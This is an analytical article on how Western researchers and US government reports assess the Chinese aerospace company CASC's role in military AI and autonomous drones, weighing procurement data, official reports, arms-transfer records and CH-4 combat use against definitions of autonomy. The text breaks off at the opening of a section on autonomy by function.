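# CASC in Western assessments of Chinese military AI and autonomous weapons

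## What CASC is and why analysts of military AI study it

The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) is a state-owned Chinese company that builds space rockets, satellites, long-range missiles and military drones. It is the main contractor of China's space programme and a major supplier of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Western researchers and the US Department of Defense often cite it when they assess how far China has brought artificial intelligence (AI) into its forces. Its drones also come up regularly in arguments about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets on their own. Some commentators attribute other companies' aircraft to CASC, and some treat any uncrewed aircraft as autonomous.

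### The company and its near-namesakes

CASC dates from 1999, when Beijing split its single state aerospace corporation in two. It is owned by the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which holds the central government's stakes in its largest companies. The group includes eight large research and production complexes, 11 specialised companies and 13 stock-market-listed companies, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *China Aerospace Science and Technology (CASC)*, a profile by campaigners who track investment in nuclear-weapon makers. CASC describes itself as the only manufacturer of intercontinental nuclear missiles in China. The profile puts its 2024 revenue at $9.6 billion, but this figure comes from a *Defense News* ranking of arms companies by defence sales, so it probably leaves out much of CASC's large civil space business. CASC announced a record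 73 orbital launches for 2025.

CASC is so large and varied that it is hard to treat as one actor. When a researcher writes that "CASC" won a contract or published a paper, the name may refer to a missile academy, a satellite firm or a small electronics subsidiary.

The other half of the 1999 split became the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC). People often confuse the two companies because they have the same owner and their acronyms differ by one letter. CASIC mostly makes air-defence missiles, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles of less than intercontinental range. It also sells some drones, which adds to the confusion.

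China's best-known military drones mostly come from a third state company, the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which also builds the country's fighter jets. AVIC makes the Wing Loong family of armed propeller drones, the main export rival to CASC's drones, and the GJ-11, a stealthy, jet-powered combat drone. A claim about "Chinese drones" may therefore not concern CASC.

### Two drone businesses

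CASC's older and larger drone line is the Rainbow series (Caihong in Chinese, hence the prefix CH). It comes from the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, a CASC research institute in Beijing, and its listed offshoot Rainbow UAV Technology (formally Aerospace CH UAV in English). The line is no longer only military. *China Military Digest February 2026* (2026), from the Indian defence institute IDSA, records that the academy flew the YH-1000S, a cargo drone with a hybrid engine, on 1 February 2026.

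Aerospace Times Feihong, the other business, belongs to CASC's electronics arm. Its products carry the prefix FH, and its marketing emphasizes AI much more heavily, including swarms, target recognition, and drones that accompany piloted fighters.

| Drone | Maker | Size and role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CH-4 | Rainbow | 18 m wingspan, about 1.3 tonnes; surveillance and missile strikes | In service in several countries |
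| CH-5 | Rainbow | 21 m wingspan, about 3.3 tonnes; the same work with a heavier load | First flight in 2015; on sale |
| CH-7 | Rainbow | Flying wing more than 20 m across; stealthy high-altitude reconnaissance | Public debut as a model in 2018; first flight announced in December 2025 |
| YH-1000 and YH-1000S | Rainbow | Cargo aircraft with a load of roughly a tonne | First flights in May 2025 and February 2026 |
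| FH-901 | Feihong | About 9 kg, tube-launched; circles, then dives on a target and explodes | On sale |
| FH-97A | Feihong | Jet of about the class of the 9 m US XQ-58A Valkyrie; "loyal wingman" for a piloted fighter | Public debut in 2022; PLA service unconfirmed |

The CH-4 and the FH-97A, at opposite ends of this table, call for different kinds of caution. The CH-4 has a long record of use by people other than its maker. Outsiders have had little evidence about the FH-97A, the most ambitious product listed, beyond air-show displays and what Feihong's staff told reporters there.

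### What the US designations mean

The United States has placed CASC and parts of its drone business on lists of Chinese military companies. The listing is weak evidence of advanced military technology, though writers sometimes use it that way.

The Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC, keeps one list, which bars Americans from trading in the listed companies' securities. In June 2021 the president applied the ban to a group of Chinese defence and surveillance firms (Federal Register, 2021). US Treasury OFAC's *China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation* entry covers CASC itself and includes no reasons. A second entry, US Treasury OFAC's *China Aerospace Times Electronics Co., Ltd*, covers a company in Feihong's chain of ownership.

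The Pentagon keeps the other list, under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The June 2026 version, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Aerospace CH UAV on the grounds that SASAC indirectly owns it and that it is directly affiliated with the PLA. It also includes AVIC, CASIC and China SpaceSat, a satellite maker in the CASC group. According to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*, the list now has 188 companies. It imposes no immediate sanctions, but from 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies, and a ban on indirect purchases follows a year later.

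The legal test concerns a company's ownership, its affiliations and whether it operates directly or indirectly in the United States. It did not require evidence that Aerospace CH UAV's drones use AI or that they work. The carmaker BYD and the drug-research company WuXi AppTec also met the test.

### Intelligentization

Most Western studies link CASC to AI through the term "intelligentization", an awkward translation of *zhinenghua*. In PLA doctrine, it is the stage of modernisation after mechanization (engines and armour) and informatization (computers and networks). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, define it as the development of AI and other emerging technologies for use in future conflicts, and report that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has pressed the PLA to speed it up.

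PLA writers treat military AI as a priority. In September 2025 the PLA's daily newspaper published an article by Chai Shan, who writes on air power, saying that the future form of air warfare is "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized". The Washington Times (2026) presented the article as an internal military report, although the PLA's own newspaper had published it. US Air Force analysts who translated it thought it carried "the imprimatur of orthodoxy", meaning that it reflects the approved view. The article is therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants, but no evidence of what CASC or anyone else has built.

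CASC, a rocket company, matters to analysts of military AI partly because companies like it have always equipped the PLA. McFaul and colleagues write that intelligentization relies on the state-owned enterprises that have long dominated China's defence industry, alongside a newer class of companies and research institutions. Beijing has tried for decades to bring civilian and defence industry closer together. Deng Xiaoping's 1978 policy pushed defence firms to make civilian goods. Under "military-civil fusion", which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi has since made a pillar of defence policy, the government also wants civilian companies to compete for defence work. Researchers study CASC partly to find out how much of the PLA's AI comes from the old conglomerates and how much from newcomers.

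The other reason analysts study CASC is its product range. An attack on a distant ship needs something to find the ship, software to recognise it in an image, a link to carry its position, and a missile or drone to hit it. CASC builds satellites, communications equipment, missiles and drones, so in principle it could put AI into every step of that chain and make the parts work together. But divisions of big state conglomerates often cooperate poorly, and the fact that CASC makes both satellites and drones does not show that its satellites supply targets to its drones.

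### From unmanned to autonomous

Writers on military drones tend to conflate four terms. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. A "remotely piloted" aircraft is one that a human operator flies or directs from a distance, even if an autopilot holds its height and heading. An "automated" function follows steps that people set in advance, such as flying between waypoints or returning to base when the radio link fails. To engineers, an "autonomous" machine chooses between courses of action based on what its sensors detect. The line between automated and autonomous is blurry, and manufacturers have an obvious interest in using "autonomous" because it sounds more impressive.

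Western work on autonomous weapons usually takes US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", as its reference point. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a revision in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports how the directive defines an autonomous weapon system: after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The definition also covers systems that an operator supervises and can override, if they can attack without further input. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision drops the word "human" from the 2012 text's "human operator", though the directive still defines an operator as a person.

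A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* distinguishes the two categories by whether the operator or the weapon judges the target. The US Congressional Research Service likewise stresses that the categories depend on the operator's role, not the technology's sophistication. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1990s that loiters until it detects a radar and then dives on it, therefore fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better than a far more sophisticated drone whose operator approves each shot.

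In a hypothetical strike, a drone takes off by itself, flies its own route and searches a valley with a camera. Its software marks a truck as a probable rocket launcher. This is automatic target recognition, and it may well involve modern AI. The drone sends the picture to an operator and circles while she decides that the truck is a proper target and approves the strike. The drone then fires a missile that steers itself to the truck. Nearly every step is automated, but the weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive because a person selected the target.

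If the drone is instead set to fire after thirty seconds unless the operator objects, she can still stop it, but it can fire without her approval. The directive classes it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If she has no link to the drone and it can attack whatever matches its target library, no one is supervising it. Just Security cites a reported example, the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can find, choose and attack targets without an operator.

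All three versions could have the same airframe, camera and even recognition software. The main difficulty in judging CASC's weapons from outside is that neither a photograph nor a sales brochure advertising "autonomous strike" would show which version a weapon is.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* has limits as a yardstick because it applies to the Pentagon's own organisations and to the design, testing and use of their weapons, not to China. Countries also have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term diplomats use at the United Nations, and China's definition is much narrower than the American one.

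### Who makes the assessments, and from what

Six bodies produce much of the work on CASC and Chinese military AI.

- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, and McFaul and colleagues wrote their study for it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI, gave the money to start it in 2019.
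- RAND is a large non-profit research organisation. Much of its income comes from the US government, and it runs research centres for the Pentagon.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank whose donors include defence contractors and government agencies. Its staff often move into and out of the Pentagon.
- The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), with substantial funding from the Swedish government, keeps the standard public database of international arms transfers.
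- The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) is the US Air Force's own think tank on Chinese air, space and missile forces, and it translates PLA texts.
- The US Department of Defense reports to Congress each year on China's military. It has intelligence the others lack, and a budget that depends in part on how threatening China looks.

Only SIPRI is outside the American policy world. The others have reasons to take Chinese military AI seriously. This does not mean they are wrong about it, but it makes the underlying evidence worth more attention than the adjectives they use to describe it.

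Procurement records are the most concrete part of that evidence. An award notice names the winner of a PLA contract and often gives the contract's value. A request for proposal describes what a buyer wants but doesn't show that anyone delivered it. Both help show whether the PLA buys AI-related goods from CASC, and what kind. McFaul and colleagues caution that their data exclude classified documents, so the public record is probably least complete for the most important weapons.

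Official reports show what the US government is prepared to assert about the PLA's arsenal, but readers usually cannot check the intelligence behind those assertions. Arms-transfer data show which countries received which drones, and roughly how many, but do not cover the software on board. The best evidence of how the aircraft behave, and how much their operators still do, comes from test flights, combat footage, crashes and customers' complaints.

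The remaining evidence is the articles and textbooks that Chinese officers and engineers write. These can show what the PLA and its suppliers want AI to do, and sometimes what worries them about it, years before any hardware exists to check the claims against.

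## What Chinese military procurement records show about CASC

CSET has published three studies of Chinese military procurement notices. CASC was the largest buyer of AI-related equipment in the 2021 study and one of the largest suppliers in the 2025 study. The 2026 study covers what the PLA asked for, not who supplied it. Most of the contracts behind CASC's rankings are small, and those that CSET describes are mostly for parts, software, test equipment and simulators.

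### CASC as a buyer in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) draws on 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between the end of March and the start of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public records of equipment contracts. The researchers searched these records for 14 terms, such as "unmanned", "intelligent", "algorithm" and "robot", and found 523 matches. They checked the matches by hand and removed 180 with no clear link to AI, such as automatic drilling equipment, leaving 343, or 1.9% of the equipment contracts.

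CASC and its subsidiaries placed 82 of the 343 orders, more than any other organisation. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and information warfare, placed 65, and the Ground Force placed 58.

The study lists CASC among "the PLA's top buyers", although CASC is a company. It appears in the data because Chinese defence companies publish their own purchases alongside the military's. The PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts; companies, research institutes and regional commands awarded the rest. When a CASC institute orders a sensor, it is presumably buying a part for something it is building, so the 82 orders are evidence of what CASC was working on and only indirect evidence of what the PLA received.

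Some of that work concerned drone swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other. PLA units and CASC institutes between them ordered air-launched drone clusters, radios that let drones form their own network, software to manage the swarm, and sensors to prevent collisions. The researchers mostly do not separate CASC's orders from the PLA's, but they identify two CASC orders. CASC's 503 Research Institute bought an AI-based radar imaging system from a company in Nanjing, and the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a state robotics laboratory, won a contract to supply CASC with a "3D intelligent collision avoidance system".

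Many of the other examples involve satellites. CASC's Shanghai academy ordered software to collect and predict data from satellites in orbit, and other institutes ordered systems to adjust a satellite's orbit or work out precisely which way it is pointing. CASC institutes and the Strategic Support Force also bought onboard image-analysis and data-fusion systems. Two of the larger CASC orders, at $800,000 each, were for automatic test equipment for Earth-observation satellites, which are hard to reach for repairs. Some of this technology could help to find targets, but none of it is a weapon that chooses them.

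It is also unclear how much of this procurement involves AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues deliberately used a broad definition that included off-the-shelf drones. Complete CH-4s appear among the public contracts from 2020, and an order for one would count as AI-related under this definition even though a person flies it from the ground. The researchers acknowledge that they often could not distinguish remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, partly because Chinese engineers use the terms interchangeably. They classified 121 of the 343 contracts as intelligent and autonomous vehicles, and only 14 as automatic target recognition.

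In 2020, the Ground Force also awarded its most expensive public AI contract, worth $890,000, to a CASC subsidiary, CASC Shenzhou Flight Vehicle, to develop a drone swarm. The researchers also describe a $900,000 Ground Force order from October 2020 to construct "drone swarm targets". This is probably the same contract with the price rounded, since $890,000 was the Ground Force's highest price. If so, what looks like the study's best evidence that CASC was building a swarm weapon may be a contract for targets that air-defence crews could practise shooting at. The researchers thought it unclear what kind of engagement the buyer had in mind.

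### The $1.6 billion estimate

CSET's summary of the 2021 study includes an estimate that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. The calculation is short. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, 41% of the budget went on equipment. If that share held, the PLA had about $86 billion to spend on equipment, and the researchers assumed that AI took the same share of this money as it did of the public contracts:

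$86 billion × 1.9% ≈ $1.6 billion

The 1.9% figure is a share of contracts, not of money, so a $1,300 contract for an alarm system, one of the 343 AI contracts, counts as much as a contract for a warship would. The method works only if AI contracts are, on average, about as large as the other purchases in an $86 billion equipment budget that includes ships, fighters and missiles, but the largest AI contract with a published price was worth $3 million.

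The contract prices allow a rough check of the estimate. The notices gave a value for 205 of the contracts, averaging about $240,000 and totaling about $49 million. (An endnote gives this total as 3.5 billion RMB, or roughly $500 million, but judging by the average it should be about 350 million RMB.) If the 138 contracts without prices cost the same on average, the full set comes to about $82 million over eight months, or a little over $120 million a year. This is less than a tenth of the estimate, and the rest would have to be spending that does not appear in the public notices.

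That spending may well exist. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their figure a floor because they argue that the most expensive AI projects are probably classified and that much of the money goes into research rather than purchases. But the true figure could be lower if AI's share of the money is smaller than its share of the contracts. The estimate also depends heavily on which contracts are used. Among those that the PLA's own service branches awarded, 5% were AI-related, which would give $4.3 billion by the same method.

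The $1.6 billion is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude guess. The same caution applies to the study's conclusion that China's military spending on AI roughly equalled America's, which rests on this figure and an earlier CSET estimate of at most $2.7 billion for defence-related AI research in 2018. Neither figure shows how much went to CASC.

### CASC as a supplier in 2023 and 2024

For their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 notices that listed prices totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, so these contracts were about as small as those of 2020.

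The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and other military electronics, was the top state-owned supplier, with 90 contracts. The researchers list CASC second and the arms maker NORINCO third, each with at least 26 contracts. They conclude that CASC is "an important player" in military AI procurement, citing CASC's two drone businesses, Rainbow UAV Technology, which won four contracts, and Aerospace Times Feihong, which won six.

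The study names two contracts from each. One of Rainbow's was for a way to measure how well a sensor payload performs on the CH-4. The payload may use AI to detect things, but the contract was for the testing method, not the payload itself. The other was for a "Ground Control Simulation System for a Certain Type of UAV". A simulator of a ground control station would most likely be used to train the people who fly the aircraft or to test their equipment. If anything, this contract suggests that the PLA expects to keep operators at the controls.

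Feihong, whose marketing heavily emphasizes AI, won one contract for a simulation system covering several types of small drone and another for a "Micro and Small UAV System". The second contract is the only one of the four that seems to be for aircraft, and its title contains nothing about AI, weapons or autonomy. None of the four concerns autonomous attack. The study does not name the other six contracts, which could be more interesting, though researchers trying to show CASC's importance would presumably have picked the better examples.

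These contracts are in the AI dataset because McFaul and colleagues included any notice that "may involve" developing or deploying AI-enabled systems, as well as hardware that might incorporate or support them, and data collection, processing or labelling. That rule is reasonable for researchers who want to map a whole industry and would rather include too much than too little, but it means that a CASC contract's presence in the dataset is weak evidence that CASC sold the PLA any AI.

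CASC's share also looks smaller when compared with that of nontraditional vendors, the companies that do not report state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, and made up 243 of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts. But only one of them, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more, so CASC remained a much larger supplier than almost any single nontraditional vendor.

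State-owned companies won more by value, however, with $242.9 million in contracts against $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors. Their average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the nontraditional vendors' average. The researchers relied on what companies disclose about themselves, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

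The study also reports that the number of AI-related notices rose by 16% between May–December 2023 and the same months of 2024, but its own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give a rise of 20%. Dividing the increase by the later count instead of the earlier one gives just under 17%, which may explain the discrepancy. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%. PLA purchasing of AI was growing by either figure, but from a small base. The researchers could not compare full years because of a gap in the data for early 2023.

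### Why the two rankings do not make a trend

The 2021 and 2025 studies measured different things, so comparing them does not show that CASC went from buying AI to selling it. Such a change would be significant, since it would suggest that a rocket company had built up its own AI expertise in about three years.

| | Notices from 2020 | Notices from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues |
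| Period | Eight months | Two years, with a gap in early 2023 |
| AI-related awards | 343 | 2,857 |
| Who was buying | PLA units, defence companies and research institutes | Mostly the PLA |
| Test for AI | 14 keywords, then a manual check | Longer keyword lists and a language model, with a manual check where they disagreed |
| Subsidiaries | Combined with the parent among buyers | Combined with the parent among suppliers, if they report one |
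| CASC's place | First among buyers, with 82 | Second among state-owned suppliers, with at least 26 |

The difference in buyers alone could account for CASC's apparent shift from buyer to supplier. The 2020 notices included thousands of purchases by defence companies, so CASC could rank as the top buyer. In the later notices the buyer was usually the PLA, so CASC was unlikely to appear except as a supplier. CASC may have bought just as much AI equipment in 2023 as in 2020.

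The swarm contract shows that CASC was a supplier in 2020. It is missing from the 2021 study's list of top suppliers, but that list seems to treat subsidiaries as separate companies, and about a quarter of the study's 273 suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises. CETC's figures suggest that this matters a good deal. CETC was joint top of the 2020 list with four contracts and had 90 in the later study, a more than twentyfold increase, while the number of AI-related awards in the two datasets grew about eightfold. Some of the difference may be real growth, but much of it probably comes from McFaul and colleagues counting subsidiaries under their parent companies, which reduced their list of repeat winners from 439 names to 338.

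Researchers could test for a trend by applying the same definition of AI and the same rule for subsidiaries to both sets of notices. CSET has posted the 2020 contract data on GitHub.

### What the PLA asked for

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

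Several requests relate to the kinds of weapons CASC makes. The PLA wanted technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, communications for swarms of different types of drone, and a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. The researchers do not report a similar concentration of requests for the steps in between, choosing a weapon and firing it, which would make a weapon autonomous under the Pentagon's definition if it performed them itself.

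However, this is not good evidence that the PLA has no interest in autonomous attack. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems in the collection, and they largely set aside the requests about autonomous vehicles, robotics and satellites for later papers. Satellites and drones are two of CASC's main businesses, so the study leaves out much of the procurement most relevant to CASC.

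The promised study of vehicles would therefore matter a good deal for judging CASC. McFaul and Bresnick returned to the same documents in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, but to make a case about American chips. The vehicle study was not among the new publications CSET featured in September 2026.

These requests are also unlikely to contain much about CASC because the PLA published them to attract bids, especially from companies that had not worked with it before, and it has little need to advertise publicly to reach CASC. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues interpret as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Readers cannot easily check this interpretation because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

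The same three researchers made a stronger claim a month later in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). They acknowledged that Chinese state media "may oversell" uncrewed and autonomous vehicles, but wrote that their analysis showed the PLA "is delivering". Their first example was swarms of aerial drones that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks on it.

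Such swarms would be important evidence about autonomous weapons if the PLA had them, but the article says only that the PLA is "developing" them, and procurement requests alone cannot show that a swarm works. The authors may have had better evidence than they published. The article draws on three years of documents, while the February study covers two, and the requests about drones may be among those they did not publish. The article also lists serious obstacles to using such systems in war, including training operators, keeping drones from destroying others on their own side, and a shortage of military data to train the AI on. It does not mention CASC.

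Some of the swarm claims in Chinese state media are about CETC rather than CASC. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), CETC claims one person can control a swarm of 96 of its drones, and its engineers told Chinese state television that the drones could finish a mission together even without a signal. Doing so would require considerable autonomy, but the claim comes from the manufacturer. For CASC, the published procurement studies document the components its institutes ordered in 2020 and the $890,000 Ground Force contract, which may have been for targets.

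### Secret contracts and vague titles

About a quarter of the 66,207 notices from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, as were roughly one in eight of the contract awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues left these out of their analysis because only the public notices included details of the buyer, the product and the price.

For CASC this is a severe limitation. An $800,000 order for satellite test equipment is trivial for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and much of its business is in missiles and military satellites, which one would expect the PLA to buy in secret. McFaul and colleagues add that companies which do well in public tenders can gain access to invitation-only and single-supplier contracts, which may never appear in public. If CASC were developing a drone that selected its own targets, it could easily be missing from the public notices, so its absence from them is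 little evidence either way.

Even the public notices often don't make clear what the PLA bought. Rainbow's simulator contract identifies the aircraft only as "a certain type of UAV", and "intelligent" can describe anything from a neural network to a warehouse inventory system. Such vague wording can make ordinary automation look like AI, or conceal a serious weapons project. For example, one of CETC's institutes won a contract for a "Data Processing and Fusion Algorithm Module", which could be part of a weather station or a missile.

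## What official reports, arms-transfer data and the drones themselves show

The U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) concluded that unmanned systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or give them extensive input. This judgment describes 2024 and does not single out CASC. It fits what outsiders have seen of the CH-4, CASC's most widely used armed drone, whose crews choose targets from a ground station. There is too little public evidence to tell whether it also fits the FH-97A.

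### CASC in the Pentagon's annual reports

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China*, has a classified and an unclassified version. The December 2024 edition covers events through early 2024. The next edition, the 25th, came out on 23 December 2025 (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*), after the Trump administration had renamed the Department of Defense. It mostly describes 2024, with some events from the first half of 2025.

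The text of the 2025 edition names neither CASC nor the CH-7. The word "Caihong" appears once, in a list of countries that have bought Chinese armed drones. The text also mentions a CASC subsidiary, the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology, in two passages unrelated to AI, without naming its parent. One is about a reusable rocket prototype that the academy flew higher than any other Chinese company had, and the other is about Shiyan-23, a satellite it built to monitor the space environment.

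CASC's products feature much more heavily in the chapters on nuclear weapons. If CASC is, as it claims, China's only maker of intercontinental missiles, then it built both the DF-31B that the PLA fired about 11,000 km into the Pacific in September 2024 and the missiles that the Department of War estimates probably now fill more than 100 silos. These missiles guide themselves after launch, and no operator can steer them. But people choose their targets beforehand, so under the Pentagon's definitions they are automated rather than autonomous. The department also notes that China has affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

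Most of the drones that the two editions single out come from AVIC. The Department of Defense cited AVIC's jet-powered Xianglong reconnaissance drone, supersonic WZ-8 and redesigned GJ-11 as milestones. It also named the BZK-005, from Beihang University, and the TB-001, from the private company Tengden. The 2025 edition adds Tengden's Scorpion B and AVIC's WZ-9 "Divine Eagle", which it calls semi-operational after sightings at an airbase in the South China Sea. The Department of War again names the BZK-005 and the TB-001 when it describes possible drone reconnaissance flights around Taiwan.

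The reports don't list all of the PLA's equipment, so a drone's absence from them doesn't show that the PLA lacks it. But anyone who cites the 2025 edition as evidence of CASC's progress in military AI is relying on passages about other companies or China's defence industry as a whole.

### From air-show displays to a judgment on autonomy

The 2024 edition's discussion of autonomous drones relies heavily on exhibitions. The Department of Defense observed "growing numbers of autonomous and teaming systems" at air and trade shows, including some for combat. It inferred that Chinese developers wanted drones to move beyond reconnaissance and electronic warfare into attacking aircraft and ground targets, and it saw "substantial development efforts" to produce swarms. These statements describe what Chinese companies are trying to build. The report also lists automatic target recognition among the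 PLA's aspirations for AI.

One line in that edition's summary sounds much stronger, describing the air force as rapidly modernizing its aircraft and drones, "matching U.S. standards". In the body of the report, the air force is only "rapidly approaching" technology typical of those standards. Neither sentence specifies which standards, and an aircraft could match an American drone in range, sensors and engine while relying just as much on its operator.

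The 2025 edition goes further and assesses what the AI does. The Department of War looked at systems in development that, according to their makers, used AI to navigate and coordinate with other unmanned systems, and found that they still depended on operators, as described above. It also assessed exhibits at the November 2024 Zhuhai air show, China's largest, including a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter that could control "loyal wingman" drones, launch pods on trucks, and aircraft with modules for releasing swarms in flight. The department divided the AI features advertised with these exhibits into "aspirational future-oriented claims" and modest present-day capabilities for narrow uses, and put AI for loyal wingmen and advanced swarming manoeuvres in the first group.

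This is the most useful official statement for judging the FH-97A and Feihong's swarms. But the word "generally" allows for exceptions, which the department doesn't identify, and readers can't tell whether it had intelligence on the software or mostly discounted what exhibitors said. The judgment is also about two years old, in a field where software has improved very quickly. In September 2025, after the period the report covers, the PLA paraded several new jet-powered combat drones through Beijing, one of which looked much like the FH-97A. That suggests the PLA wants such aircraft, but displaying them on trucks doesn't show how they choose targets.

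The department was more definite about satellites, reporting that the PLA was "investing in and fielding" automated detection and tracking from low orbit and persistent imaging from a much higher orbit. CASC builds many of China's military satellites, so some of this may be its work. However, the satellites named in the same passage, the Jilin-1 series, come from another company, Chang Guang.

The rest of the chain from satellite to missile still seems to rely on people and organisations, and to be slowed by them. The Department of War expects that, in a missile campaign against Taiwan, the PLA would probably struggle to assess the damage from its strikes quickly enough to recommend further attacks, because the coordination involved is complicated.

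### Exports and revenue

Both editions list buyers of "strike-capable Caihong and Wing Loong" drones, a category that combines CASC's main export line with AVIC's. Seven countries appear in both: Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Pakistan, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The Department of Defense edition also lists Jordan, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia. The Department of War edition, a year later, omits those three and adds Ethiopia, Morocco and Myanmar, without explaining the change.

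The 2025 list is evidently incomplete, since a country can't undo a past purchase. It also omits the Democratic Republic of Congo, although the previous edition records that China sold it nine armed drones in 2023. That passage does not name the model, but press reports at the time identified the drones as CH-4s.

The combined list is a poor guide to CASC's own sales. It shows that Pakistan bought Caihong drones, Wing Loongs or both, but gives no numbers or dates. Other reporting indicates that Pakistan has both. Kazakhstan's drones are Wing Loongs, so its appearance on the 2024 list isn't evidence of a CASC sale.

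SIPRI's Arms Transfers Database is better suited to this question because it records each model separately. SIPRI compiles it from public sources such as official statements, company announcements, the trade press and photographs. Each entry lists the supplier, buyer, model, and numbers ordered and delivered, with uncertain entries marked as estimates. To compare volumes across different weapons, SIPRI gives each type a "trend-indicator value" based on its production cost rather than the price paid.

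The database leaves out software, so a CH-4 that an operator must fly by hand and a CH-4 that could find its own targets would have the same entry and the same value. An update from CASC that changed how a customer's drone attacked would not appear either. A long list of CH-4 buyers is therefore evidence that the drone has sold well and spread widely, but not that autonomous weapons have spread with it.

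SIPRI's estimates of company revenue have a similar limit. They cover sales of military goods and services at home and abroad, but CASC doesn't publish a clear split between its military and civil business, so researchers must estimate it. When SIPRI's Nan Tian and Fei Su first made systematic estimates for Chinese arms companies in 2020, they left CASC out for lack of reliable financial information. SIPRI has since added it to its annual Top 100. Even an accurate figure would combine nuclear missiles, satellites and drones, and drones are probably a small part of the total.

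SIPRI estimated that the combined arms revenue of the eight Chinese companies in its ranking fell by 10% in 2024, to $88.3 billion, and linked part of the fall to contracts that the authorities had postponed or cancelled. It named CASC among the companies where corruption investigations had led to reviews and delays. The US Department of War gives a consistent account. It describes investigations that concentrated on rocket and missile procurement in 2023 and then spread to most of the defence industry, with at least 26 current and former managers at state arms suppliers investigated or removed.

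The previous edition mentions the detention of the head of China's "largest missile manufacturer". The Department of Defense doesn't name the company, but it may be CASC, whose chairman lost his seat on China's top political advisory body in December 2023.

### The CH-4 in service

Iraq has the best-documented record with the CH-4. Its forces began using the drone against Islamic State in 2015, and by 2018 its defence ministry claimed about 260 strikes with a success rate close to 100%. Outsiders can't check that rate, and militaries seldom publicise their misses. Still, strike footage shows that the drone could carry a missile to a target and hit it. Photographs from Iraq show crews at consoles in a ground station.

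By mid-2019 maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully mission capable, according to the US inspector general for the campaign against Islamic State, who relied on information from the American-led coalition. Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale the same year, after owning them for about three years, and the trade press reported that it was dissatisfied with them.

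The same inspector general's report described serious trouble keeping Iraq's American-made ScanEagle drones in the air, so some of the problem was probably Iraqi maintenance rather than Chinese engineering. But the complaints match a wider pattern. The Department of War writes that some potential buyers regard Chinese arms as lower in quality or reliability, and that China makes up for this by offering flexible payment and accepting minerals in exchange.

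The way crews used the CH-4 in strikes is better evidence of how autonomous it is than the fleet's poor availability. Grounded drones show weak support and perhaps weak parts, but a highly autonomous aircraft can lack spare parts as easily as a simple one. The CH-4's usual missile, the AR-1, homes in on laser light reflected from the target. A person has to aim the laser at a particular truck or building and keep it there, with help from the camera's tracking software. The missile then steers itself to the target that person chose.

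### Autonomy, function by function

The term "autonomous" covers functions that have little to do with each other, and a CASC drone may perform some of them without help but be unable to perform the rest.

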